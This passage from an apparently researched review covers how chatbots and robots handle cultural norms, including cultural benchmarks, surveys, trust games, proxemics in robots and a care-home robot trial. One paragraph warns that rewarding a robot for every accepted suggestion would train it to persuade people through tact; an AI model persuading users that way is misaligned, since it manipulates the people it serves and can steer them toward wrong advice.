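The American average of 64 percent becomes (64 − 60) ÷ 40, or 0.10, and the Indian average of 49 percent becomes (49 − 40) ÷ 60, or 0.15. The models would then be slightly better at Indian manners than at American ones. Agreement could easily differ between countries in this study, because all three Americans were volunteers at the researchers' university, while the Dutch, Mexican, Japanese and Nigerian participants came from a recruitment website. The published percentages therefore don't establish that models know Western manners best, though they may well. Havaldar and colleagues have released their data, so anyone can count the correct replies for each country and calculate the real guessing scores.

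### Norms for people and norms for an AI

*Culturally-Aware Conversations* treats the model as an outside expert on how two people should talk. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) also considers the model as a participant, and separates human-AI norms from human-human norms.

Some norms apply both to what a chatbot says to its user and to what it advises the user to say to other people. One example is a Canadian norm against bringing up someone's wealth, relationships or politics uninvited. Suppose a woman in Toronto asks a chatbot for questions to break the ice at a dinner party. If it suggests asking the other guests what they earn, it encourages her to break the norm, and it would break the norm itself by asking what she earns. That question would be reasonable if she had asked for help with her household budget.

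The distinction is one of six dimensions in a taxonomy of norms. The table applies all six to another example, a Sudanese norm that guests should arrive at gatherings on time out of respect for the host's preparations.

| Dimension | What it records | The Sudanese norm |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural context | The society that has the norm | Sudan |
| Situational context | Whether the norm is general or tied to a situation | Tied to social gatherings |
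| Interactional context | Whether it applies between people, between a person and an AI, or both | Between people |
| Domain of conduct | Whether it concerns behaviour, belief or language | Behaviour and belief |
| Mode of articulation | Whether the wording gives an instruction or describes what people do | Instruction |
| Basis of adherence | Whether people follow it because of law or social pressure | Social pressure |

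Cheng and colleagues classify norms about physical actions, such as those at a dinner party, as applying only between humans, because chatbots do not act physically. They expect this classification to change as AI systems gain abilities.

The test uses norms from NormAd, an existing collection of etiquette from many countries, with 40 prompts for each norm. The prompts combine four kinds of request (for a recommendation, an opinion, a piece of writing or an explanation) with five scenarios, and each combination appears once with the country named and once without. In the first scenario, the user challenges a human-human norm, and in the second, the user needs advice that takes it into account. The third tempts the model to break a human-AI norm, and the fourth requires the model to keep one. The fifth is a control in which the norm is irrelevant.

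In the second step, the model answers each prompt. An LLM judge then picks out the norms relevant to the prompt, listing human-human and human-AI norms separately. Finally, another LLM judge decides whether the answer violates any of them. An answer violates a human-human norm if it encourages or justifies the user's breach of that norm. For example, people in Egypt leave a little food on the plate to show appreciation of the host's generosity, so a model would violate this norm by telling a visitor that it's polite to finish everything. For a human-AI norm, the judge considers only the model's conduct towards the user.

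Cheng and colleagues ran the test in May and June 2025 on three models that are now well behind the leading ones. The table gives the percentage of violations.

| Model | Human-human, country not named | Human-human, country named | Human-AI, country not named | Human-AI, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22 | 16 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 15 | 11 | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

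All three models had fewer violations for Western countries such as the United States and Sweden than for China or South Korea. Naming the country produced a clear improvement only for Gemini, and only with norms between people. Claude's violation rate rose from 4 to 7 percent, which may be noise, since the figures come from a single run.

The rates for prompts that don't name a country are hard to interpret. If the judge still applies the norms of the country the researchers wrote the prompt for, a model can count as violating an Egyptian custom even when nothing in the conversation suggests the user is in Egypt.

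### How far to trust the judges

Cheng and colleagues present their results as a demonstration and have not yet checked the judges against human experts, which they call an important step for future work. Low violation rates are especially sensitive to the judges' mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged 5 percent of acceptable answers, a model that never violated a norm would still have a rate of 5 percent, which is about Claude's rate. An error of that size is plausible, because in the taarof study GPT-4's ratings differed from the researchers' on 6 percent of replies even though it was given the expected behaviour. Vague answers also violate few norms, so a low rate does not necessarily mean that a model has good manners.

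The human-AI figures are based on norms for people, a more basic problem that better judging would not fix. The judge, itself a language model, selects the norms in NormAd that seem relevant to an AI's tone or style, and the human-AI columns show how often models break them. Nobody asked users in Egypt or South Korea how they want a chatbot to address them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that existing collections contain few norms for human-AI interaction.

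### Awareness, sensitivity and competence

*Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues, 2026) offers three terms for what such benchmarks measure. Cultural awareness means knowing a culture's practices accurately. Cultural sensitivity means describing cultural differences respectfully, without treating one culture as the standard. Cultural competence means adapting to new information as a conversation goes on.

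In one example from the literature, a user from Japan asks for help apologising to an older colleague for a mistake at work. A model shows awareness if it can identify formality as important in Japanese workplaces, and sensitivity if it avoids presenting this as a rule for every workplace and generation. If the user then mentions that the colleague is an old friend who hates ceremony, a competent model would make the apology less formal without being asked.

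Culturally-Aware Conversations measures awareness, in this case knowledge of which style suits which country, although Nejadgholi and colleagues list it among the tests of competence. Their definition of a test of competence requires several turns, so that a new cue can appear after the model's first response. In this benchmark, the model picks a reply to a fixed opening line instead of writing one, and the conversation ends before it can learn anything new about the people.

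The human-human part of Cultural Compass also depends mainly on awareness, although the model has to apply its knowledge when giving advice. The human-AI part seems to fall between the three levels, because a model that shows a user suitable deference in its first reply is not reciting a fact, describing a cultural difference or adapting over several turns. Nejadgholi and colleagues say the levels are not rigid categories.

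*A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (2026) divides the subject differently, into sensing that culture matters in an interaction, scoping it, and responding fluently. Another limit of Culturally-Aware Conversations is that it doesn't test sensing, because its prompts name the country and tell the model to act as an expert in intercultural communication. But a user who wants help with an apology may never mention where she lives.

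### What people say they want from AI

Neither benchmark includes evidence on whether people hold an AI to human norms at all. According to a long-standing view called Computers Are Social Actors, people apply ordinary social rules to computers even when they know that no person is involved. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites this view along with evidence that people trust machines more when the machines follow etiquette. Cheng and colleagues cite research indicating that people relax some norms with an AI, such as returning favours, and may expect it to be more deferential than a person would be. If they do expect more deference, an assistant with the manners of a polite colleague could still seem presumptuous to its user.

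These expectations may also vary by culture. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each person read about one of six imagined systems, such as an AI that manages a home or one that monitors endangered species. They rated how important it was for people to control the AI and to feel connected with it. They then chose nine times between a passive and a more active version of their ideal AI, with each passive choice scored 1 and each active choice scored 2.

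| Average answer | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese | Effect size (η²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 0.05 |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 0.17 |
| Preference for an active AI (1 to 2) | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 0.33 |

Chinese, African American and European American respondents differed little on control, which all three groups considered important, and much more on how active an AI should be. About 82 percent of the Chinese respondents preferred an AI with feelings and emotions, compared with 44 percent of African Americans and 24 percent of European Americans. Similarly, 89 percent of the Chinese respondents preferred an AI that behaves differently in different situations to one that behaves consistently, compared with 40 percent of African Americans and 33 percent of European Americans. An assistant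 that adjusted its manners to each situation would therefore match the stated preference of most of the Chinese respondents and go against that of most of the Americans.

The Chinese respondents were younger, more often men and higher on the income scale than the Americans, but the differences in their answers remained after Ge and colleagues adjusted for this. The study still relies on what people say they want, so it has the weaknesses that Kitayama saw in questionnaires. Ge and colleagues say they do not know whether the answers predict how people interact with AI. A person may like the idea of an AI with feelings but be irritated by a chatbot that sounds hurt. The questions are also too general to show how a chatbot should word a correction or a refusal.

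A later study, *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots* (Folk, Wu and Heine, 2025), found a similar cultural difference. Relative to a conversation with a person, students of East Asian background expected to enjoy one with a chatbot more than students of European background did. The study has the same limitation, since the conversations were hypothetical, as PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* points out.

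### How people behave towards AI

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, had 600 people in Japan and 604 in the United States each play one of two games once, for real money, with either a person or an AI. In one game, the first player can either end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player. The table shows how often second players chose to share after being trusted.

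| Second player's country | First player was a person | First player was an AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 34% |
| Japan | 66% | 56% |

The American participants were much more willing to exploit an AI than a person, even though they expected both to cooperate. They felt bad about exploiting people but not machines, whereas the Japanese participants felt similarly about both. The difference between the countries was statistically significant, although the ten-point gap between AIs and people within Japan was not. That doesn't prove that Japanese people make no distinction.

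This supports Ge and colleagues' general claim that relations with AI vary by culture. It also counts against the idea that everyone extends human norms to machines, since most of the Americans did not return an AI's trust. But the game measures how people treat an AI, not how they want it to treat them. Someone could share points fairly with an AI and still expect it to address them deferentially.

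In the first study of *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes in their own languages, on everyday subjects such as food. On a rating scale, 75 percent then described the chatbot as conscious. But when the researchers asked what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness, while about 32 percent mentioned the flow of the conversation and 23 percent the speed of its responses. A questionnaire that asked only about consciousness would have shown that most users rated the chatbot as conscious, but not that hardly any of them brought this up unprompted or that many noticed its timing.

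In the second study, 2,400 people in six countries each talked to one of four versions of the chatbot. The researchers varied its style, which was either neutral or casual, with emojis, a human name and uneven response times. Separately, they varied its warmth, including whether it asked friendly follow-up questions. People wrote more to the casual and warm version than to the neutral and factual one, but in a paid trust game they entrusted the two versions with almost exactly the same number of points.

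In Brazil, humanlike design made people more inclined to use the chatbot again and to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version that was casual but not especially warm had the opposite effect, and people also said they trusted it less. Only about 100 people used each version in each country, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory.

The Japanese reaction may seem to conflict with Karpus and colleagues' finding that people in Japan treat an AI much as they treat a person. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users, who are familiar with humanlike machines, may be quicker to find them inauthentic. But the users may instead have disliked the chatbot because they held it to human norms, since a Japanese person might also be put off by a human stranger who opened with slang and emojis. In that case, a more formal chatbot could have seemed just as human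 without offending them. The study can't distinguish the two explanations, because the casual version changed the formality, name, picture and timing together. Researchers could separate them by keeping the human name and picture and changing only how formally the chatbot speaks.

In *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans* (2025), participants could tag a chatbot during the conversation, for example as "disrespectful". Americans used that tag less for a chatbot that helped them deliberate than for a more opinionated one. Talking to the deliberative chatbot was also associated with greater empathy across cultures among Americans, but not among Latin Americans. The study suggests that the chatbot's manner may have suited Latin Americans less well. Unlike a survey, tagging doesn't require people to predict or remember their reactions, but they still have to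 notice what bothered them.

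## Distance, touch and directness in robots

A robot that brings an old woman her tea faces many questions of manners that chatbots don't, because it has a body. It has to approach from some direction, at some speed, and stop somewhere. She may find the robot unfriendly or be unable to reach the cup if it stops two metres from her chair, and she may lean back if it stops at her knees.

Urakami and Seaborn (2022), in *Nonverbal cues in human-robot interaction*, argue that people read meaning into a robot's mere presence, the noise of its motors, and anything it fails to do. Designers therefore adopt some custom even for a robot that stands still, whether or not they think about it. Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, warn that robots developed in one society often carry its assumptions about distance, communication and social roles into others.

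Edward Hall coined the word proxemics for the study of how people use the space around them. *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2017) summarises the four zones he described in 1966. Intimate distance is up to 46 cm, personal distance between friends is 46 to 122 cm, social distance for more formal dealings is 122 to 210 cm, and public distance is anything beyond that. Hall thought people in Arab, Latin American and southern European countries stood closer together than North Americans, northern Europeans and Asians. The norm for how close to stand is largely tacit, since most people notice when a stranger stands too close but few could give the limit in centimetres.

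### Early experiments

Eresha, Häring and colleagues (2013), in *Investigating the Influence of Culture on Proxemic Behaviors for Humanoid Robots*, had 12 Arab and 12 German participants meet two Naos, real humanoid robots 56 cm tall that had their lights on but did not speak or move. In one task, each participant placed the second robot at a comfortable distance from the first, as if the two robots were having a friendly chat. In the other, the participant placed the robot and then joined the imaginary conversation.

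| Average distance | Arab participants | German participants |
|---|---|---|
| Between two robots chatting alone | 40 cm | 42 cm |
| Between the robots when the person joins in | 60 cm | 59 cm |
| Between the person and the robots | 66 cm | 86 cm |

The groups differed only in where they positioned themselves. Eresha and colleagues suggest that neither group saw the robots as members of its culture. If so, people may follow their own customs with a robot that talks to them but not expect the robot to share those customs.

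The result is in centimetres, so it avoids the problems of rating scales. But individuals varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 cm among the Arabs and 26 cm among the Germans. With only 12 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 40 cm.

In a follow-up, the robots walked up to the participant, said hello and then spoke gibberish, so that what they said could not influence anyone. They stopped 65 cm away in one version and 85 cm away in the other. The results were inconclusive, although Eresha and colleagues thought they pointed towards a preference for the distance of one's own group. The study therefore shows what distance people choose, but not whether they mind when a robot stands closer or farther away.

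*Cultural Differences in how an Engagement-Seeking Robot should Approach a Group* (Joosse, Poppe and colleagues, 2014) examined which approaches people in different cultures consider appropriate when a robot tries to join a group. Some of the same researchers later warned against copying human manners too closely in *Making Appearances* (Joosse, Lohse and colleagues). They did not expect norms for approaching people to carry over exactly to robots, because robots have features that people lack. For instance, a Nao reaches an adult's knee or thigh, and a distance that feels close with a robot that size may feel very different with one as tall as a person.

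Trovato, Zecca and colleagues studied how Egyptians and Japanese people reacted to robots' greetings. According to Hussain, Bhura and colleagues (2026), in *S.E.A.G.R*, the 2013 study found that a greeting suited to the person's culture improved acceptance and reduced discomfort.

Other experiments concerned directness. A robot helping someone choose a walking route could say "Take the second one" or mention that the second one has more shade. In 2009, Rau, Li and Li compared such explicit and implicit recommendations with Chinese and German participants, in their own language or in English. Eresha and colleagues report that the Chinese participants found the robot more likable, trustworthy and credible when its recommendations were implicit, while the Germans were less likely to accept them.

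Wang, Rau and colleagues continued this work in *When in Rome* (2010). *A framework for Culture-aware Robots based on Fuzzy Logic* (Bruno, Mastrogiovanni and colleagues, 2017) describes it as part of a series in which American, Chinese and German participants made decisions about an unfamiliar subject and could rely on a robot assistant's suggestions. The robot's style affected how often people followed its advice. Bruno and colleagues infer that people trust a robot more when it shares their conventions.

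Counting how often people follow a robot's advice has an advantage over asking whether they like the robot, because it measures what they do. But it is a risky alignment target, because a style that suits the user's culture also makes her more likely to follow the robot's advice when it recommends the wrong route. A developer who rewarded a robot for every accepted suggestion would be training it to persuade people, partly through tact.

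### Turning a survey score into a distance

Bruno and colleagues, working within CARESSES, an EU-Japanese project on a culturally competent robot for elderly care, wanted a general rule to replace the customs that designers build in by accident. Their framework can set a robot's stopping distance based on how individualist the user's country is, as scored from 0 to 100 in Hofstede's surveys.

The method is fuzzy logic, a way of calculating with categories to which something can partly belong. The researchers first had software sort the scores of 110 countries, and it settled on two groups, which amount to low and high individualism. A country near the middle belongs partly to both. For each group, a smooth curve gives the degree of membership at any score c:

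membership = α₁ × exp(−(c − β₁)² ÷ γ₁²) + α₂ × exp(−(c − β₂)² ÷ γ₂²)

The software chooses the six constants so that the curve fits the sorted countries. Two rules then connect the groups to distances between 45 and 120 cm:

- If individualism is low, the distance is close.
- If individualism is high, the distance is far.

"Close" and "far" are fuzzy categories as well, so 60 cm might count as mostly close and slightly far. Suppose L and H are the country's memberships in the low and high groups. Each rule applies only as strongly as the membership allows, which gives every possible distance p a height:

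h(p) = the larger of min(L, close(p)) and min(H, far(p))

distance = ∫ p × h(p) dp ÷ ∫ h(p) dp

The last line finds the point where the shape drawn by these heights would balance if it were cut out of card. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a country has L = 0.8 and H = 0.2. "Close" falls in a straight line from 1 at 45 cm to 0 at 120 cm, and "far" rises from 0 to 1 over the same range. The height is then 0.8 from 45 to 60 cm, slopes down to 0.2 at 105 cm, and stays there until 120 cm. The shape balances at 72.6 cm, so the robot stops there.

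Bruno and colleagues' fitted curves give a distance of 69.9 cm for a score of 38, the average for Arab countries, and 100.7 cm for Germany's score of 67. They say these figures agree with Eresha and colleagues' measurements, but the Arab figure is 4 cm larger than the measured one and the German figure is 15 cm larger. The predicted gap between the two is 31 cm, compared with a measured gap of 20 cm.

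The agreement on which group stands closer is not evidence for the framework, because Bruno and colleagues wrote that difference into the two rules, drawing partly on Eresha and colleagues' experiment. A fair test would use countries that the rules were not based on.

The framework also gives everyone with the same score the same distance. The German participants' distances had a standard deviation of 26 cm, which is more than the 20 cm between the German and Arab averages. So even if the national figure were right, the robot would stand at the wrong distance for many Germans.

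Bruno and colleagues partly address this by letting designers add other characteristics. In their second example, extra rules make the robot stand farther from men than from women: 64 cm from an Arab woman, 85 cm from a German woman, 88 cm from an Arab man and 109 cm from a German man. Gender changes the distance by 24 cm, slightly more than the 21 cm difference between Germany and the Arab countries.

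Anyone can read the framework's rules and object to them, which is harder when a distance is hidden in a robot's navigation code. Changing a rule can be as simple as replacing "far" with "close". But the rules are reliable only if survey scores predict how close people stand to each other. Bruno and colleagues say the framework needs more and larger experiments, and input from experts on culture.

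### Preferred distances in 42 countries

Sorokowska and colleagues collected the largest dataset that bears on this link, from 8,943 people in 42 countries, recruited from the general public instead of from universities. Each person looked at a drawing of two human figures above a scale from 0 to 220 cm, imagined being one of them, and marked where the other should stop for a comfortable conversation. The average distance was 135 cm for a stranger, 92 cm for an acquaintance and 32 cm for a close person. The study involved no robots and did not observe where participants actually stood.

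This is still a questionnaire, but it asks about the conduct itself, and in centimetres instead of degrees of agreement.

The researchers tested whether a country's collectivism predicted its interpersonal distances and found no sign that it did in any of the three cases. Hofstede's scores did not cover all 42 countries, so the researchers used an index of how much people favour their own group. The result is therefore not a direct test of Hofstede's framework, but it does count against the general idea behind it, that people in collectivist societies stand closer together.

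Temperature predicted distance better than collectivism did. For each extra degree in average yearly temperature, people wanted strangers about 0.8 cm closer and close friends or partners about 1.3 cm farther away. Nobody has a good explanation for why the effects go in opposite directions, and Sorokowska and colleagues offer theirs as speculation.

The reversal also means that a country's norms for personal distance can't be summarized in a single number. MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017) reports that Romanians wanted strangers to stand farther away than people in any other country studied did, but were among those who stood closest to people they knew well. The Romanian sample had only 48 women and 8 men, so the country's exact rank is doubtful. Across all the countries, though, the correlation between distance from strangers and distance from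 close people was only 0.38, so the two share about 14 percent of their variation.

Lifehacker Australia lists Saudi Arabia among the countries with the largest preferred distances in the study, but with the average Arab score, the framework would bring a robot to within 70 cm of a Saudi user. The framework also puts the robot about 24 cm closer to women than to men, although women in the 42 countries wanted strangers about 4 cm farther away than men did. Sorokowska and colleagues note that most earlier studies found women standing closer, so the disagreement may come from the methods or from changing customs.

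A robot's designers also have to decide which of the three relationships applies. Bruno and colleagues' range of 45 to 120 cm is almost exactly Hall's zone for friends. If a user regards a new robot as a stranger, the average person in Sorokowska and colleagues' study would want it to stop at 135 cm, which is beyond the framework's range for any country. After a year of daily help, the same user might be happy for it to come much closer. Eresha and colleagues' participants stood well within the zone for friends on first meeting the Naos, perhaps because the robots were small.

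### A greeting for each passport

Some designers still base a robot's behaviour on a person's nationality. In Hussain and colleagues' system, a robot at a conference scans a visitor's badge, looks up the nationality the visitor gave, and chooses a greeting from a table. A Japanese visitor gets a bow, an Indian visitor a namaste, an American the offer of a handshake and a Nigerian a nod. If the badge matches no profile, the robot nods and says hello. Whatever their nationality, the robot greets people who are between 0.5 and 2.5 metres away and steps back if they come closer.

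The system then adjusts the gesture to the visitor's mood, which it estimates from the face. It performs the full movement for a relaxed person, but cuts the size and duration to 65 percent for a stressed one, to be less intrusive. The designers meant to change only how the robot performs the greeting, but when the gesture is a bow, this also changes its meaning. A deeper bow generally shows more respect in Japan, so a stressed Japanese visitor would receive less deference than a relaxed one.

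Hussain and colleagues present their low-cost prototype as a proof of concept and have not tested it on users. They acknowledge that a machine that looks nothing like a person may seem patronising when it performs a namaste, and that the table records how people greet each other, since nobody asked visitors how they would like a robot to greet them. They suggest letting visitors choose a greeting when they register, which would solve most of these problems at a conference.

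### Touch gestures from a language model

A care robot may also have to touch people. Ren and Belpaeme (2025), in *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction*, tested whether language models can accurately describe how touch conveys emotion in different cultures. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o generate ways to express 12 emotions by touching someone's bare forearm or hand, with a Chinese, Belgian or unspecified cultural context. For anger, the generated touches included a swift slap to the back of the hand for Belgium and a quick, firm drag down the arm for China.

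The 90 participants read the descriptions in English, imagined a robot touching a person or a person touching a robot, and picked the emotion from a list of 13 options, including "none of these". Random guessing would be right about 8 percent of the time. Half of the 36 Chinese participants and half of the 36 Belgian participants read the Chinese versions, and the rest of both groups read the Belgian versions. Another 18 people, whose culture the researchers did not specify, read versions written for no particular culture.

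When the version matched the reader, both the Chinese and the Belgians recognised six emotions more often than chance: anger, fear, gratitude, love, surprise and sympathy. When it did not match, they recognised only one or two. The table averages the published figures for those six emotions.

| Description written for | Reader | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| China | Chinese | 38% |
| China | Belgian | 15% |
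| Belgium | Belgian | 34% |
| Belgium | Chinese | 15% |
| No particular culture | Unspecified | 34% |

Each group did worse with the other's version, so one group's better English cannot alone explain the result. Ren and Belpaeme conclude that the models can adapt touch to a culture. But as the last row shows, people who read descriptions with no cultural tailoring did about as well as those who read descriptions tailored to them. Tailoring may therefore have made the gestures harder for outsiders to understand without making them clearer to insiders. To find out, researchers would have to give the untailored versions to Chinese and Belgian readers as well.

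People can also recognise what a robot's touch means and still find it inappropriate. Participants judged about 29 percent of the robot's touches inappropriate even when the version matched their culture, compared with 12 percent when a person touched the robot. When they judged the other culture's version, the figure for the robot's touches rose to 40 percent among Belgians and 35 percent among Chinese participants. They even found some gestures they interpreted as love inappropriate, such as fingertips running lightly down the arm, probably because these seemed too intimate.

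Ren and Belpaeme think some of the stranger gestures may have occurred because they placed few social limits on the models. They also cite earlier research in which people preferred a robot's touch when it served a practical purpose, such as guiding or helping them. When a care robot steadies a patient's elbow, how the touch feels depends on how hard the robot grips and how long it holds on, and a written description can hardly convey that.

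### Sharing a pavement in Germany and Japan

People also encounter robots they did not choose to use. Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, surveyed 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan about an autonomous cleaning robot. Participants saw one still picture of the robot, which is about a metre long and high, and read about an encounter with it. They then rated whether they would accept such robots in their city on a seven-point scale. German participants averaged 5.74 and Japanese participants 5.44.

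The difference is small (Cohen's d of about 0.2). The Japanese participants reported more fear and a greater sense of threat (d of about 0.55 for emotional threat). These results don't fit the popular image of Japan as unusually fond of robots.

The differences between the Japanese and German ratings may partly reflect how people use rating scales. On most questions, the Japanese averages were closer to the middle of the scale, which made them lower for acceptance, usefulness and trust and higher for fear and threat. If Japanese respondents tend to avoid the ends of a scale, that alone would produce much of this pattern. The exception is enjoyment, which the Japanese participants rated higher.

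Zeng and colleagues also used a statistical method to infer which attitudes lead to acceptance. In both countries, people who saw stronger social support for such robots accepted them more. Usefulness, interest and a lack of anger directly affected acceptance in Germany, as did trust, surprise and a lack of fear in Japan. The researchers estimated the order of the other attitudes from the data but fixed acceptance in last place beforehand, so the analysis could not detect whether accepting robots leads people to trust them.

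The survey measures whether people would tolerate the robot's presence, but has no questions about how close it may come or who should step aside when it meets someone on a narrow pavement. A person who answers 6 may still resent a robot that makes her step into the road.

### When a robot should act unasked

Li, Milani and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, did ask about that kind of encounter, along with 14 other situations involving a household robot. Londoño and colleagues cite the study as an experiment showing that Americans and Chinese people differ in how much initiative they want from a robot. It was an experiment in that the researchers randomly varied details, such as whether the emergency was a fire or a burst pipe. But the 301 American and 435 Chinese participants answered an illustrated online questionnaire without meeting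 a robot.

They rated each possible action from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table gives some of the averages.

| Situation | What the robot does | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| An emergency while the owner is in the bathroom | Goes straight in | 5.35 | 4.56 |
| | Knocks first | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| A dinner guest may be allergic to a dish | Interrupts and tells everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 |
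| | Does nothing | 1.66 | 4.21 |
| A grocery order lacks payment details | Asks the owner | 5.97 | 5.35 |
| | Looks in the purchase history | 3.72 | 4.47 |
| Someone approaches on the wrong side of a hallway | Moves aside to suit the person | 5.61 | 4.64 |
| | Keeps to its own side | 2.65 | 3.34 |

Li and colleagues conclude that Chinese people see robots as more autonomous, while Americans see them as machines that should obey rules and their owners. Answers to the payment question support this, since both groups preferred the robot to ask for the details, but the Chinese participants were more willing to let it find them itself. Answers about the first two situations suggest the opposite, since Americans were more in favor of a robot taking the initiative to walk in on its owner or interrupt a dinner.

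The groups may instead have weighed the drawbacks of a robot taking initiative differently. The Chinese participants were more reluctant to let the robot break a social rule, while the Americans were more reluctant to let it use personal information without asking. A single setting for how proactive a robot should be could not represent either group.

The Americans were also older, with an average age of 41 against 31 for the Chinese participants. The allergy question may not have meant the same thing in both countries either. Li and colleagues point out that food allergies are less common in Asia and that people there take them less seriously. A Chinese participant who thought the robot should keep quiet may have pictured a mild rash, while an American may have pictured a trip to hospital. The difference would then reflect beliefs about allergies more than manners. In both countries, the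 most popular action was for the robot to tell only the owner.

The scenarios did reveal one pattern that a general question about directness would miss. When someone asks the robot to judge an outfit, American participants preferred honesty to tact (5.40 to 3.94), and whose outfit it was made no significant difference. Chinese participants preferred tact overall (5.14 to 4.69), but this depended on the relationship. They preferred tact for the owner's friends (5.63 to 4.20) and honesty for strangers (5.61 to 4.47). A robot that was equally direct with everyone in China would be too blunt with its owner's friends or too evasive with strangers.

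## A trial of culturally adapted robots in care homes

Most robot experiments on culture ask people which behaviour they prefer. CARESSES, the EU-Japanese project behind the fuzzy-logic rules for distance, then tested whether a culturally adapted robot benefits people. This is a demanding test, because a robot can follow a custom perfectly without improving anyone's life. In 2019, the project's researchers lent care-home residents in England and Japan a Pepper, a talking humanoid robot 4 feet tall, and measured their wellbeing and loneliness before and after. Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial*, describe the study as the first randomised trial of cultural adaptation in a healthcare robot.

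### How the robot guessed and learned

*The CARESSES EU-Japan project* (Bruno, Chong and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that starts with assumptions about a person's cultural group and corrects them using what the person tells it. The initial assumptions came from Hofstede's national scores, supplemented with information about the person's own group. In one scenario, written by nursing experts, the robot meets Mrs Christou, a 75-year-old Greek Cypriot who moved to Britain at 20. The experts consider her culture respectful of hierarchy, so the robot asks if she would prefer to be called Kyria Maria ("Kyria" is Greek for "Mrs"), and she says yes. Here the robot uses the survey score only to choose a question, and her answer determines how it addresses her. In the same scenario, however, the robot hugs her before asking her anything.

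*Culturally-Competent Human-Robot Verbal Interaction*, by Bruno, Menicatti and colleagues, describes the knowledge base that holds the robot's information about culture. One layer lists things that might matter to anybody, such as breakfast foods and festivals. A second gives the probability that each applies to a member of a particular culture, on five levels from 0.05 to 0.7. The researchers estimated these levels from the literature and the web because precise statistics are very hard to obtain. A third layer records what is true of the individual. Ham for breakfast gets 0.4 for English people and miso soup gets 0.1, so the robot asks an English resident about ham first. Her answer then replaces the estimate with 1 for yes or 0 for no. In the paper's example, the imaginary Mrs Smith has miso soup but not ham, so her values become 1 for miso soup and 0 for ham.

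One answer can also change the estimates for related topics, which the researchers call propagation. The robot does this with a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. To take an invented example, suppose that 10 percent of English residents are keen on Japanese culture. Of these, 70 percent like sumo and 60 percent like miso soup, compared with 10 percent and 5 percent of everyone else. Before the robot asks anything, the chance that a resident likes miso soup is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05, or about 0.11. If she says she likes sumo, the chance that she is keen on Japanese culture rises from 0.1 to

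(0.1 × 0.7) ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.44

and the chance that she likes miso soup rises to 0.44 × 0.6 + 0.56 × 0.05, or about 0.29. Propagation saves the resident a lot of questions, but it can spread a mistake too. If she said yes to sumo only to be polite, she may hear a good deal more about Japan.

The robot's understanding of speech was limited. Bruno, Menicatti and colleagues describe a version from the year before the trial that picked out keywords and recognised multiple-choice answers such as "never" or "I love it". Occasionally it invited the person to talk freely, waited for them to finish, and carried on without analysing what they said. The designers wanted only reliable answers to enter the knowledge base.

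### The trial

Eight care homes in England and one in Japan took part. Staff nominated 134 residents. The researchers screened them for memory problems, aggression and frailty, and invited 99, of whom 45 agreed, 35 started and 33 finished. The most common reason for refusing was tiredness. The 33 who finished had an average age of 82. Fifteen identified mainly with English culture, 15 with Indian culture and 3 with Japanese culture. The plan in *The CARESSES study protocol* (Papadopoulos, Hill and colleagues, 2020) was to have 15 from each culture.

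The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about Japan. But the researchers recruited the English and Indian residents from care homes in the same country, and both groups spoke English with the robot. A system that inferred residents' culture from their country would have treated both groups the same way.

Twelve residents received the culturally adapted robot, 11 received a less adapted one and 10 continued usual care. Veeva's *CARESSES testing and evaluation phases*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the allocation as purposeful, but the protocol and the 2021 paper report random allocation, balanced by gender. Neither the residents nor the staff knew which robot was which. Each resident with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks, starting with a training session, and could use the robot as much or as little as they liked. Both robots could chat,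 play music, videos and simple games, and contact relatives.

The adapted robot started with information about the resident's cultural background and a knowledge base for English, Indian or Japanese culture. The other robot had a smaller, generic knowledge base and no information about the resident's background. In the second week, both began to learn from the resident's answers, but only the adapted robot used propagation. With an English resident, the adapted robot might wave and bring up football or the Second World War, while the other might bow and ask about sumo or Bollywood films.

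The table gives average scores before and after the two weeks. Residents rated the robots' cultural competence after one week and again after two.

| Measure | Adapted robot | Less adapted robot | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional wellbeing (0 to 100) | 83.0 to 89.3 | 74.2 to 74.9 | 82.8 to 67.6 |
| Overall mental health (0 to 100) | 77.6 to 78.4 | 73.5 to 68.0 | 76.2 to 63.3 |
| Freedom from emotional limits on daily activities (0 to 100) | 86.1 to 90.3 | 87.9 to 60.6 | 73.3 to 53.3 |
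| Loneliness (8 to 32, higher is lonelier) | 14.9 to 14.3 | 18.8 to 17.2 | 15.7 to 16.5 |
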